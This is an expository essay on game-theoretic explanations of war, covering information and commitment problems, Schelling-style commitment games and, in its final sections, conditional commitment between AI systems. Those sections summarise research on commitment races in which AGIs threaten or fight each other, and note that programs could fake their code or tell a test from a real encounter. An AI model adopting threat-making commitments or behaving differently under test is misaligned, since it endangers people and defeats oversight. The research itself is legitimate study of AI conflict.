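The government could still offer 1 a year from the start. Both types would accept, so acceptance would reveal nothing and the ratchet effect would not arise. But the government may prefer to fight for a while and see whether the rebels survive.

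Another year of fighting wastes 1. But if the rebels collapse, the government saves 9, because it no longer has to pay them 1 a year from next year. A weak group collapses half the time, so fighting is worthwhile if the government thinks the chance that the group is weak is above about 22 per cent.

Suppose the government initially thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the rebels are weak. It makes an offer that neither type will accept, and they fight. If the rebels survive the year, the chance that they are weak falls to one in five. The government then offers 1 a year and the war ends. If it had initially thought the two types equally likely, it would have fought for two years before making a serious offer.

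More frequent offers do not help. If the government can revise its terms after a month instead of a year, a weak group enjoys the good terms for only a month before they get worse. As the interval shrinks, the gain from accepting almost disappears, but the group still benefits from being mistaken for a strong one.

If the government is certain that the rebels are weak, it offers them only the little they expect to gain from fighting, and they accept. If it is only almost certain, weak rebels have a reason to fight on in the hope of passing for strong ones. Fearon finds that when the government can make offers in quick succession, this slight doubt can lead to a long war of attrition instead of immediate peace.

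### What a binding promise would change

If the government could promise to pay *x* every year, a weak group would accept 0.55, since 10 × 0.55 equals the 5.5 it expects from refusing. A strong group would refuse anything below 1. The group's response to any offer between 0.55 and 1 would therefore reveal its type, and a weak group could settle without fighting.

This is the strongest case for calling an information problem a commitment problem. Solving it would take only a promise not to exploit what the rebels reveal, not an early treaty. In the example, the government would find that promise hard to keep. Once it knows that the rebels are weak, it can expect about 2.64 a year from fighting them to the end, but it keeps only 2.45 if it pays them 0.55.

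But the binding promise does not prevent all fighting. A strong group refuses 0.55 and fights for a year before the government offers it 1. The government could have avoided that year of fighting by offering 1 at the start, but it gambles that the rebels are weak, as B did in the opening example. When it believes there is a one in three chance that the group is weak, the gamble is worth about 20.8 to it, while offering 1 at the start is worth 20.

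If the government knew whether the rebels were weak or strong, there would be no fighting. It would offer a weak group 0.18 and a strong group 1, and both would accept. Disclosure therefore prevents more war here than binding offers do, but a weak group would never volunteer the information, because it would end up with terms worth 1.8 instead of 5.5. If strong groups proved their strength, the government could infer that a group that stayed silent was weak. But in Fearon's model strong groups have no reason to offer proof, since they get 1 a year either way.

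Fearon writes that it is "not right to draw too sharp a distinction" between information-based and commitment-based explanations, but he does not conclude that one cause reduces to the other. His model supports this more modest view, since war occurs in it only when the rebels have private information and the government cannot keep its word.

### When weaker commitment shortens a war

A government may also be unable to commit to refusing the other side a better deal later. This can shorten a war, because the other side has less reason to accept a bad offer and the government has less reason to make one.

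Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100 and agree that A would win a war with probability 0.6. War would cost A 10 and B either 5 or 25, with equal probability, and only B knows which. War is then worth 50 to A, 35 to a resolute B with low costs, and 15 to a reluctant B with high costs. A can safely demand 65, which leaves B with 35. But if A can make a single final demand, it does better by demanding 85. A reluctant B accepts and a resolute B fights, so A expects 67.5.

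Now suppose that refusing leads to a day of fighting, after which A can make another demand. If only a reluctant B would accept 85, A would learn from a refusal that B is resolute and would immediately lower its demand to 65. A reluctant B would expect this and refuse 85 too, because a day of fighting does little damage and the lower demand would leave it 20 better off. A therefore gains almost nothing from starting high, and the two sides settle quickly near 65.

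The Coase conjecture, named after the economist Ronald Coase, holds that private information causes almost no delay if the side making offers can revise them very quickly. In the standard version, an agreement binds once the parties reach it, but the side making offers cannot commit to withholding a better offer later. That side would prefer to be able to commit to a single offer, because it would then get better terms on average, even though it would sometimes have to fight.

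The Coase conjecture is a problem for the claim that private information causes war because the parties cannot commit. In this example, private information causes a war if A can commit to its demand, but hardly any fighting if A cannot. Preventing the war through commitment would require a different commitment, such as a treaty fixing the split at 65 to 35.

In *Armed Conflict Bargaining* (draft, March 2021), Fearon and Jin confirm this result for a war that either side may win militarily. When the rebels hide only their costs of fighting, the length of the war approaches zero as the interval between offers does. In one numerical example, the longest possible war lasts three months if the government makes monthly offers and three days if it makes daily ones. The side making the offers still faces some resistance at first, so brief fighting before a deal is common.

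### Offers that the proposer can withdraw

The ratchet effect also disappears in some bargaining over costs. Fey and colleagues take the standard single-demand game and let the proposer withdraw its offer after the other side accepts, then make a new, final demand. They prove that the proposer does not do this, even when acceptance reveals weakness.

The example with A and B shows why. When a reluctant B accepts a demand for 85, A learns that war would cost B 25. But B now keeps only 15, which is what war is worth to it, so it would fight if A asked for more. A therefore gains nothing by reopening the deal, and the outcome is the same as if the agreement were binding, including the war with a resolute B.

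In Fearon's model, a weak group can refuse, survive the fighting and receive the terms meant for a strong group. To get it to accept instead, the government must offer more than the group could get by fighting to the end. The group could lose this extra amount through the ratchet effect. In the game with a withdrawable offer, by contrast, a refusal leads to war, so B has no chance of better terms later and A does not have to offer B anything extra.

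Fey and colleagues attribute the difference to fighting, which in Fearon's model gives the government a separate source of information about the rebels. Their own model has no informative battles, and only the costs of war are private. If the proposer in their model can make another offer after a refusal, agreement may come late, because the proposer can weaken its opponent by delaying the opponent's chance to go to war. As the loss from delay shrinks, the outcome approaches that of the single-demand game. This does not contradict the Coase conjecture, which requires that the proposer can always make another offer, because their basic model has only two rounds and the last offer is final.

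Their result weakens the claim that hidden information causes war because agreements aren't binding. In their game, the outcome is the same whether or not the players can commit to agreements, so the ability to commit would not prevent the war.

### Hidden strength and slow settlements

The Coase conjecture can fail when a party hides its strength, even if accepted offers are binding. In 2007 Fearon claimed that binding offers would nearly eliminate fighting in his model if the government could make them quickly enough. Fearon and Jin reverse that conclusion and acknowledge in a footnote that a 2013 version of the work analysed binding offers incorrectly.

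In *Long Wars*, Baliga and Sjöström (2023) prove that the fighting can last in any equilibrium of such a game. They compare what each side could get by fighting until someone collapses. Suppose a government and a rebel group dispute revenue of 100 a year, and fighting leaves each of them with 40. On average, the government would last 20 years and a weak group two years, while a strong group would never collapse. The group is equally likely to be weak or strong, and both sides discount the future at 5 per cent a year.

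1. A strong group can expect the equivalent of 70 a year by fighting to the end, so it will never accept less.
2. The government doesn't know which type it faces, but can expect about 53 a year on average by fighting to the end. It cannot afford to offer 70 immediately, because that would leave it with 30.
3. A weak group can always refuse every offer below 70, as a strong group would. If an offer of 70 came soon, a weak group could expect almost 70 too.
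4. But there is not enough revenue for that. After allowing at least 53 for the government, and 70 for the rebels in the half of cases where they are strong, a weak group can expect at most about 23.

An offer of 70 must therefore come late enough, or be unlikely enough, that pretending to be strong is worth no more than 23 to a weak group. Baliga and Sjöström's formula implies at least a 60 per cent chance that a strong group is still fighting after a year. This holds however quickly the government can make new offers, even though any agreement would be permanent. The result resembles the earlier one about procedures that cannot guarantee peace, but also gives a minimum length for the war.

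This mechanism does not always apply when the rebels' strength is private information. If the government thinks the rebels are likely enough to be strong, it offers good terms immediately. In this example, it does so when it believes the chance that they are weak is below about 15 per cent.

Fearon and Jin calculate how long such wars could last when accepted offers are binding. In the examples below, the government initially thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the rebels are weak, and it discounts the future at 5 per cent a year. The averages cover only cases in which fighting breaks out.

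| What the rebels hide | Time between offers | Average war | Longest war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their costs | A month | 1.9 months | 3 months |
| Their costs | A day | 2–3 days | 3 days |
| Their costs and a small difference in strength | A month | 4.4 months | 9 months |
| Their costs and a small difference in strength | A day | 3.2 months | 6.6 months |
| Whether the government can defeat them | A month | 3.4 years | 8.7 years |
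| Whether the government can defeat them | A week | 3.0 years | 8.5 years |

A strong group has a 51 per cent chance of eventually winning, and a weak one has a 49 per cent chance. Adding this small difference in strength more than doubles the average length of the war when offers come monthly, and extends it from a few days to months when they come daily.

Fearon and Jin compare this with buying a used car, where a buyer who cannot tell good cars from bad ones risks paying too much for a bad one. A government that raises its offer risks conceding more to a weak group than it would have lost by fighting it. If only the group's costs of fighting are hidden, the government gains from any deal a strong group would accept, whichever type it faces, so it wants to settle quickly. If the group's strength is hidden, some of the offers the government must make before it satisfies a strong group would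 be worse for it than fighting a weak one, so it is in no hurry to make offers that a weak group is likely to accept.

### How much of the war commitment removes

Fearon and Jin also analyse what happens if the government can return to war after the rebels accept an offer. The government would then keep an agreement only if it was better than fighting, given what the rebels' acceptance revealed. Offers that would be bad bargains with a weak group become useless, because the rebels know the government would break them.

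Their formulas can be used to compare different kinds of commitment in a single case. Suppose revenue is 100 a year, and fighting gives the government 30, a strong group 50 and a weak group 10. A weak group would last a year on average, while a strong one could not lose. The initial belief and discount rate are the same as before.

| What the two sides can commit to | Longest possible war |
|---|---|
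| No accepted offer that the government would regret | 5.0 years |
| Any accepted offer | 2.7 years |
| A mediator's whole plan, including how long to fight | 1.6 years |

In the first case, the government makes no serious offer for five years. If the rebels survive that long, the government is confident enough of their strength to offer 50, which both types accept. Making accepted offers binding cuts the longest war almost in half. The mediator does even better by giving a weak group an immediate settlement and making a group that claims to be strong fight for 1.6 years before it gets 50. Fearon and Jin call this plan's assumptions unrealistic because both sides would have to commit to fighting for a fixed time. Some fighting remains in all three cases, though there would be none if the government knew the rebels' type.

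The advantage of binding offers also depends on who has the bargaining power. The longest war lasts five years if a weak group gets only its value for fighting once it reveals itself. If the group instead gets the best terms that the government would still prefer to war, the longest war falls to about 2.7 years, almost the same as with binding offers. In that case, the government starts with serious offers that a weak group may accept, then stops when any higher offer would leave the government worse off than fighting a weak group.

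During the long period without serious offers, the dispute can look indivisible. The government will not keep an intermediate agreement with a weak group, and a strong group would not accept one. Fearon and Jin point out that this apparent indivisibility comes from the bargaining, not the thing in dispute.

In this model, as in preventive war, a side refuses a deal that would leave it worse off later. Under the ratchet effect, though, the balance of power can stay the same while the opponent's beliefs change. The lack of a binding promise matters in both cases, but the ratchet effect also requires one side to have private information to reveal.

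### Evidence from wars and experiments

The predicted pattern of long fighting followed by a sudden settlement is common in real wars. Fearon and Jin report that since the Second World War the median civil war has lasted eight years and the longest more than 60. For wars between states, the median is 3.4 months and the longest about ten years. Governments and rebels usually announce aims that the other side will not accept, and they stick to those aims for a long time, even after major battles.

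The political scientist Dan Reiter studied 22 important decisions about ending six wars between states. He found that leaders often kept their demands unchanged after serious defeats, and sometimes raised them. Two of the main reasons were fear that the enemy would not keep an agreement and fear that concessions would look weak.

Fearon and Jin argue that the other leading explanations fit this pattern less well. If both sides begin with mistaken optimism, they should adjust their offers steadily as battles correct their estimates. Fearon and Jin also object that a shift in power alone would not explain why many wars end in negotiation. That objection is less persuasive, since Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model produces negotiated endings without any private information. Reiter's evidence is also ambiguous, as Fearon and Jin recognise, because leaders who doubt an enemy's promises may fear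 a shift in power or fear revealing weakness.

The distinction affects what an outsider should do. Better military analysis might end a war caused by mistaken optimism. But if the rebels are afraid to reveal weakness, Fearon suggests that a third party could help more by guaranteeing the agreement, so that the government cannot change the terms after the rebels accept.

Laboratory experiments have also compared private information with the inability to commit. When power was about to shift between the players, the commitment problem sharply increased conflict, but adding private information made no significant difference. This suggests that the two causes need not reinforce each other. But the commitment problem came from a known change in power, so the results do not show whether people fight to avoid revealing weakness. The players also stood to lose only small sums of money.

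## Wars that binding commitment leaves in place or causes

In the wars discussed so far, at least one side could not make a binding promise or could not prove what it knew. But the power to make irrevocable commitments can itself cause a war, even between sides that know each other's strength, costs and aims.

### Schelling's letters

Schelling imagined a buyer and a seller who each know the worst price the other would accept. The first to make a firm offer gets nearly all the gain, because the other can only take it or leave it. But if they bargain by post, and an offer binds its author as soon as he signs it, the seller may sign his own offer before the buyer's arrives. Neither breaks a promise, but the sale fails because, in the words that Baliga and Sjöström quote from Schelling, "both are bound to incompatible positions".

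Governments can bind themselves in a similar way by occupying land. In the 1750s, France and Britain sent expeditions into the Ohio River Valley and built forts there. The historian Higonnet, whom Baliga and Sjöström cite, thought both governments meant to claim the territory, not to start a war. Local commanders then made decisions nobody had foreseen, their forces clashed, and neither government could back down.

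A government can also bind itself by declaring that a stake is indivisible. In a 2005 lecture on the causes of war, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev uses Jerusalem as an example. If Israel makes any division of the city depend on a referendum that would probably fail, the other side must give way or fight. But the other side can make the same declaration, and then a peaceful settlement may be impossible.

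### A game in which each side can demand 70

The economist Vincent Crawford turned Schelling's idea into a formal model in 1982, and Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen developed it in 2008. In their models, an attempt to commit may fail. A leader who takes a public stand may find that he can still retreat, because the loss of face depends on how others interpret the retreat. The example below follows a game that Baliga and Sjöström built on this work.

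A and B each hold 50 of a prize worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning the whole prize and loses 20 whether or not it wins, so war is worth 30 to each. Both decide simultaneously whether to try to bind themselves to a demand for 70. An attempt lowers a side's payoff by 1 and succeeds half the time. If neither side succeeds, both keep their 50. If only one succeeds, the other concedes, because the 30 it keeps is as good as war. If both succeed, their demands add up to 140 and they fight.

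| A's choice | A's payoff if B does not try | A's payoff if B tries |
|---|---|---|
| Try to commit | 59 | 44 |
| Do not try | 50 | 40 |

A does better by trying, whether or not B tries, and the same is true of B. So both try, and they go to war a quarter of the time. Each expects 44, although each could have kept 50 if both had left things as they were.

The danger of war does not deter A, because war happens only if B's attempt succeeds. In that case, A would have conceded and kept 30 if it had made no attempt, and it expects the same 30 from war. By making the attempt, A therefore loses only the initial 1 when B succeeds, and may gain another 20 when B fails.

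If an attempt succeeds with probability *q*, A gains 20*q* from trying when B does not try and 20*q*(1 − *q*) when B does. When an attempt costs less than 20*q*(1 − *q*), which is 5 in the example, both sides try and war breaks out with probability *q*². If an attempt cost between 5 and 10, each side would want to try only if the other did not.

The danger of war remains even if attempts to commit always succeed. A would then not want to try if it knew that B was going to, so one side might commit while the other conceded. But if nothing settles which side commits, the only symmetric equilibrium has each side trying 95 per cent of the time, and they fight in about 90 per cent of cases. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007), in *Disagreement and Authority*, find the same pattern when commitments are irrevocable and easy to make. Disagreement is highly likely in the symmetric equilibrium, even though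 both negotiators know how much there is to gain and that the other is rational.

Making war more destructive can also make it more likely. Baliga and Sjöström show this for a version in which each side privately knows how much an attempt to commit would cost it. Suppose these costs are spread evenly between 0 and 20. Each side then tries to commit 40 per cent of the time, and the risk of war is 4 per cent. If war cost each side 30 instead of 20, an uncommitted side would concede 80 to avoid it. With more to gain, each side would try about 55 per cent of the time, and the risk of war would rise to about 7 per cent.

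A and B could avoid these wars with a binding agreement, made in advance, that neither will try to commit to a demand. Baliga and Sjöström assume that the two sides cannot make one, because Schelling saw attempts to commit as part of bargaining itself. Taking away both sides' power to bind themselves to demands would also remove the cause of these wars, but it would not prevent a war over shifting power.

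The first version of this game has complete information, so its war would count as a pure commitment problem under Powell's definition. His category therefore groups wars that happen because the parties can make binding commitments with wars that happen because they cannot, though the two kinds share no mechanism.

### When commitments are less dangerous

The result depends on when the parties can commit and how long a commitment lasts. In the game above, they can commit only before negotiations begin. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* studies parties who take turns making offers, and finds that they reach a deal immediately. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) let commitments wear off at random. Negotiators begin with incompatible demands and hold out until one side's commitment lapses, so they reach a deal, but only after a delay. The faster commitments wear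 off, the more equal the eventual terms.

Whether binding commitments waste gains also depends on how many parties must consent. According to *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, when a group must agree unanimously there is always an equilibrium in which commitments waste some of the gains, whereas under any majority rule every equilibrium is efficient, because a majority can leave out someone who has committed to too large a share. Two states trying to avoid a war are in the same position as a group that must agree unanimously, since each needs the other's consent.

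People also seem to commit less aggressively than the theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of participants divide 12 euros. One proposed a split, and the other stated the least she would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. In one treatment, both could first bind themselves irrevocably to a minimum share, without seeing the other's choice. The theory predicts that the responder will claim 10 euros and get it, but both sides committed to roughly equal shares. In later rounds, they lost almost nothing to disagreement, while pairs who could not commit continued to lose a significant amount.

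Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity fit this behaviour best. The result is encouraging, but an even split is an obvious choice for two strangers dividing a few euros. Rivals over territory may disagree about what is fair.

### Public promises

A commitment can cause war even when the other side sees it in time. *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises* (Tarar and Leventoğlu 2008) studies leaders who make public promises that they would suffer for breaking. It finds that, contrary to what other theorists had argued, a resolute leader can't use such promises to prove resolve and so avoid war when the parties can divide the prize.

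Suppose war is worth 55 to a resolute A and 40 to a reluctant one, and only A knows which type it is. War is worth 30 to B, so B will concede at most 70. A resolute A could promise its public that it will accept no less than 60. But a reluctant A would make the same promise, because B would then have to offer it 60 too. To distinguish itself, a resolute A has to demand more than 70. B then knows that A is resolute, but it would rather fight than meet the demand.

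A more moderate promise can prevent a war. Suppose B puts the chance that A is resolute at 40 per cent. Without any promises, B does best to offer 40 and risk a war, which gives it 48 on average, compared with 45 from a safe offer of 55. Now suppose both types of A promise to accept no less than 50, and breaking the promise would be worse for A than fighting. Even a reluctant A will now reject anything below 50. Offering 50 and risking a war gives B only 42 on average, so B makes the safe offer instead. The promise prevents war by making the risky offer less attractive to B, although B has learned nothing about A's resolve.

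### Races to commit first

A side that learns of an irrevocable demand before making its own usually does best to give in. Each side therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has done. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this incentive could lead advanced AI systems into a dangerous race.

Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat, even a malicious one, unless it worries enough about its reputation. It also makes threats whenever it expects them to work. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

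An agent is first in this race if it fixes its own policy before learning about the other's, even if it acts later in time. Agents are therefore under pressure to commit before thinking much, although all of them would do better if they learned more about one another beforehand.

Kokotajlo gives the example of two artificial general intelligences that each decide, early on, to punish anyone who bullies them. Their standards for what counts as bullying differ slightly and are taken from two formal theories of fair bargaining. When they meet many years later, their earlier decisions commit them to all-out war.

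Such standards can clash. Suppose A and B are to divide 100 units, B can use at most 50, and both get nothing if they fight. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, so each gets 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A has bound itself to punish departures from the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to punish departures from the Nash solution, each sees the other's claim as bullying. If each had adopted the other's standard, their claims would have left about 17 units to spare.

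The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, describes a similar danger in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. An AI could promise to drop its demand if the two demands clashed, but it might fear that the other would exploit the promise by demanding more.

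If one side saw the other's commitment in time, it would give in and prevent such a war. But it would also get the worse share, so it has a reason not to look. One side may therefore want to reveal its commitment while the other would prefer not to find out, unlike in the earlier examples of disclosure, where a strong party wanted to show its strength and its opponent was glad to know.

Kokotajlo considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, so they may be rare among AI systems too. He replies that an AI could bind itself just by altering its code, might be harder to retaliate against, and might care less about its reputation. Another objection is that a capable AI would foresee the disaster and choose a better commitment. He answers that the race rewards committing early, when the AI may not yet be wise enough to do so. He describes his claims as "weakly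 held" and does not say that disaster is the default outcome.

A side can also discourage excessive demands without making any of its own. In the earlier game, suppose B considers an equal split fair and accepts a demand for 70 only half the time. A then expects 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 30 = 50, so it gains nothing by demanding 70. B loses nothing by this policy, because it gets 30 whether it concedes or fights. If B accepts slightly less than half the time, A does worse by demanding 70 than by leaving things as they were.

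This policy prevents war only if A anticipates it and adjusts its demand. If A has already bound itself to demanding 70, the two will fight half the time. The policy also does not settle what is fair. If A sincerely believes that it deserves 55, B has to refuse about one time in five to keep A from gaining by its demand, so a disagreement over five points carries a serious risk of war. That risk is still far lower than in Kokotajlo's example, where war is certain.

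*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 reply about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argued that an agent can escape another agent's influence by making its own commitment before simulating that agent. Within days, the post's author found what might be a fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster. Delaying the simulation does protect an agent from pressure to give in, but it leaves both agents in the position of Schelling's letter-writers.

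### Four other proposed causes

Peace and war may both be stable outcomes, as in the coordination failure that Fearon suggested to Powell. Suppose peace is worth 50 to each side, attacking a peaceful opponent 40, fighting when both attack 30, and waiting while the other attacks 20. Each side keeps the peace if it expects peace and attacks if it expects an attack. Powell objected that this leaves open which outcome the sides will reach. Baliga and Sjöström offer an answer for cases where each side privately knows its own cost of attacking. In an example that meets their conditions, only about one type in twenty would attack an opponent it knew to be peaceful, but fear of that type leads others to attack, and the fear spreads until every type attacks. A binding treaty would prevent the war in both cases, so the removal claim holds. In the simple case, however, the treaty would need no enforcement,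 because neither side gains by breaking a peace it expects the other to keep. War in that case happens because the sides lack a reason to expect peace, not because they are unable to bind themselves.

A binding agreement to disarm would remove wars that states fight because they cannot afford to deter each other for ever. The mechanism differs from that of preventive war. Powell calls it "a different type of commitment problem", while Slantchev's lecture lists the costs of peace as a separate cause. War can break out even when a year's arms cost less than war would destroy, because in Powell's model each side may also gain by preparing for an attack before the other does. Suppose two very patient sides spend 15 per cent of their resources on arms each year, and war would destroy 20 per cent. If A's chance of winning is 10 percentage points higher when A prepares and attacks than when B does,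 this adds 8 points (a tenth of the 80 per cent that war leaves) to the cost of peace. The total of 23 exceeds the 20 that war would destroy, so at least one side prefers to attack.

Preventing wars that a government fights to stay in office requires an agreement within the state. In the earlier example, A's rulers held out for about 79 while B would concede at most 68, and no treaty between A and B could close the gap. By Powell's formula, a constitution could close it by reliably giving whichever faction was out of power at least 24 per cent of what A has, instead of 10, because the rulers would then lose less if they lost office. The removal claim therefore holds for agreements between the factions but not for treaties between the states. The case for a shared mechanism is also strongest here, since the rulers fight to avoid a shift in power towards their domestic rivals. The argument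 does not cover leaders who choose war simply because the losses fall on others.

Two sides without private information may also disagree about who would win, because they started with different beliefs before seeing the same evidence. The political scientists Smith and Stam explored this possibility in 2004. It fits neither of Powell's categories, since there is no private information and his complete-information models require both sides to agree on the odds. In the earlier example, where A put its chance of winning at 0.8 and B put its own at 0.5, neither a fixed split nor a lottery satisfied both sides, even with a court to enforce it. Signing early would not help if the disagreement was there from the start. The two sides might still agree to a contest, such as a realistic military exercise, in which the winner takes the whole prize and each side thinks its chance of winning is the same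 as in the war. A would expect 80 from it and B 50, so both would prefer it to fighting. The removal claim is true only if such a contest exists and the loser has to accept the result.

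## Conditional commitment and disclosure between AI systems

A government that loses a contest can still fight, because nothing in how it works forces it to accept the result. A computer program, however, does what its code specifies, and another party can read that code, run a copy to see how it behaves, or write a program whose actions depend on it. Software agents may therefore be able to make conditional commitments that states cannot, where a conditional commitment is a binding promise to act in a certain way if the other party has bound itself in a certain way.

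### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from John von Neumann's point in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. The earlier first-strike example, with a 60–40 split as the peaceful outcome, shows why this matters. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 60, 40 | 32, 48 |
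| A attacks | 64, 16 | 48, 32 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both prefer the split to a war in which both attack.

Suppose each side submits a program instead of choosing an action. A computer gives each program the other's text and then runs both. A and B submit the same program: "If the other program is identical to this one, hold back; otherwise attack."

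1. The texts match, so both programs hold back and the sides get 60 and 40.
2. If A submits any other program, the texts differ and B's program attacks.
3. A then gets 48 if its new program attacks and 32 if it holds back, so it loses by switching. B would likewise fall from 40 to 32 or less.

Tennenholtz calls a pair of programs like this a program equilibrium, since neither side gains by switching to a different program. The game is played only once, so peace doesn't depend on the threat of later retaliation. Surprise is also impossible, because B's program reads A's before either acts.

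War is still possible when each side can read the other's program. If both submit programs that always attack, neither gains by switching. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that every equilibrium in which players choose actions without randomizing remains an equilibrium when they submit programs instead. Readable programs make peace possible, but each side must still expect the other to submit a peaceful one.

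### Programs that need not be identical

Requiring identical code makes the agreement fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a trivial change, such as an added comment, would make two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. AI systems from different developers would fail the test.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) introduced one alternative, which uses mathematical proof. Each program searches for a proof that the other will hold back, and attacks if it finds none. What each program does therefore depends on what it can prove about the other, and a theorem by the logician Martin Löb resolves this apparent circularity. If a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if the statement had a proof, the system can prove the statement itself.

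If there were a proof that both programs hold back, both would find it and hold back, so what it proved would be true. The proof system can establish this implication from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both hold back. The programs find this proof and hold back as long as they search through long enough proofs. An attacker can't exploit either program, because each holds back only if it proves that the other will, and no valid proof could show that an attacker will hold back.

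A more trusting program holds back unless it can prove that the other will attack. Yet by the same reasoning, two copies of it attack each other, because "both programs attack" is now the statement that would be true if it had a proof. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when the trusting program meets the cautious one, the cautious program attacks and the trusting one holds back. Swapping "attack" and "hold back" turns each program into the other, so they must take opposite actions. Since the cautious program never holds back against an attacker, it must be the one that attacks.

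Proofs may also be impractical for modern AI, because, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, instead proposes a program that runs the other one. With a small probability it holds back unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. The unconditional part keeps two such programs from simulating each other for ever, because some simulation eventually holds back and each program above it in the chain copies that choice.

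Holding back unconditionally some of the time gives an attacker a small opening. If the program does so 5 per cent of the time, a B that always attacks gets 0.05 × 48 + 0.95 × 32 = 32.8, slightly more than the 32 it would get against a perfect defence but well below the 40 it gets from peace. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

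All these designs require A to see the code that will actually control B. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if a side can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but acts differently, the equilibria in definite actions lead to the same outcomes as in the original game, which in the example means only war. Testing a program from outside doesn't solve this problem if the program can distinguish a test from the real encounter. Conditional commitment between programs therefore already depends on verifiable disclosure, at least of the code that determines what each side will do.

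Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations drawn from eight programs, in which more successful programs became more common. With full transparency, every simulated population ended in complete cooperation, although universal defection was also an equilibrium. Cooperation generally declined as programs learned less about each other. The simulations suggest that the cooperative equilibrium might emerge, but they use a few hand-picked programs and a long process of trial and copying, which two AI systems facing a single crisis would not have.

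### A folk theorem for commitments

Tennenholtz also proves that in any game, programs can support every combination of payoffs that the players could produce by choosing their actions independently, provided each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. For A and B, those minimums are 48 and 32. Economists call such results folk theorems. The best-known ones apply to repeated games, where the threat of future punishment supports cooperation.

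*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extends the result from programs to conditional commitments in general. Players choose "commitment devices", which could be programs, contracts or lawyers with known habits. For any two-player game, the paper constructs a single set of devices whose equilibria include every achievable outcome that meets both players' minimums. The devices are voluntary, so either player may decline to commit and then choose an action that the other player's device cannot predict.

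Commitment devices must not contradict each other. If two shops both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each device respond to the other device rather than to the action it produces. For example, a shop could promise to match the price printed in its competitor's advertisement, because that price is fixed in advance.

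Their theorem also covers outcomes that need a lottery. In one of their games, a player who fights while the other gives way gets 10, and the other gets nothing. If both fight, each gets 2, and if both give way, neither gets anything. If the players randomise independently, the best equal expected payoff is about 3.1 each, because they sometimes both fight or both give way. If their devices use a fair draw to decide who gives way, each expects 5.

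Neither player has to trust the other to run the draw. Each device could carry a randomly chosen 0 or 1, with the first player winning if the two numbers match. A player can't change the odds by not choosing its number at random, as long as the other player does. This is the lottery Powell had in mind for indivisible stakes, and here the devices force the loser to comply.

The theorem therefore covers first-strike wars and wars over indivisible stakes. It could also cover preventive war if A's device still controlled A's behaviour after A became strong. But Kalai and colleagues assume a fixed game whose payoffs both players know. If A could be strong or weak and B could not tell which, a device would also have to deal with A's private information.

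### What commitment achieves without disclosure

In *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013), the economist Françoise Forges extends the folk theorem to players who make conditional commitments after learning their types. These commitments can support exactly those achievable outcomes in which each type gets at least what it could secure for itself and no type gains by passing itself off as another.

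Those are also the conditions that made war unavoidable in the earlier example where each side is equally likely to be strong or weak. Reading each other's code does not help if the code shows how an agent will respond to each possible type but not which type the agent is. Conditional commitments could at best match the earlier arbitrator, who left a third of cases to end in war.

### Conditional disclosure

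DiGiovanni and Clifton let a device control both what its owner does and what its owner reveals. They explain why this is necessary with an example adapted from Slantchev and the political scientist Ahmer Tarar. Two countries dispute some territory, and only the second knows how strong its army is. That army also has a weak point at one of two sites. Inspectors measuring the army would discover the weak point, and the first country could then attack it whether or not the two had settled the dispute. The second country therefore keeps inspectors out. If it is strong but the first country thinks it is probably weak, they go to war.

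Adding weak points to the example with strong and weak sides shows what each capability contributes. If the attacker hits the right site, it gains 5 and the victim loses 30. If it hits the wrong site, it loses 10. A side that has to guess would lose 2.5 on average by attacking, so it doesn't attack.

Suppose a strong A proves its strength and so exposes its weak point. Even if B then conceded as much as it could without preferring war, the attack on that weak point would reduce A's expected payoff from the settlement from 76 to 46, less than the 56 it expects from war. A weak A that disclosed would have at most 14 after the attack, less than the 24 it expects from war. Neither type discloses, so the ability to disclose does not prevent war.

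Devices that control both actions and disclosure can solve the problem:

1. Each side learns its type and then submits a device.
2. If the devices match, each side discloses its type and weak point to the other.
3. Two sides of the same type split the prize equally. If a strong side faces a weak one, the strong side gets 74. Nobody attacks a weak point.
4. If the devices don't match, neither side discloses anything and they fight.

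A strong side now expects 62 and a weak side 38, compared with 56 and about 37.3 under the best arbitrator. A side that submits a different device gets only its expected payoff from war and learns nothing it could exploit.

| What the sides can do after learning their types | Result in the example with weak points |
|---|---|
| Make binding commitments | War in at least a third of cases |
| Disclose verifiably | Neither type discloses, so the risk of war is no lower |
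| Make both actions and disclosure conditional | Peace is an equilibrium |

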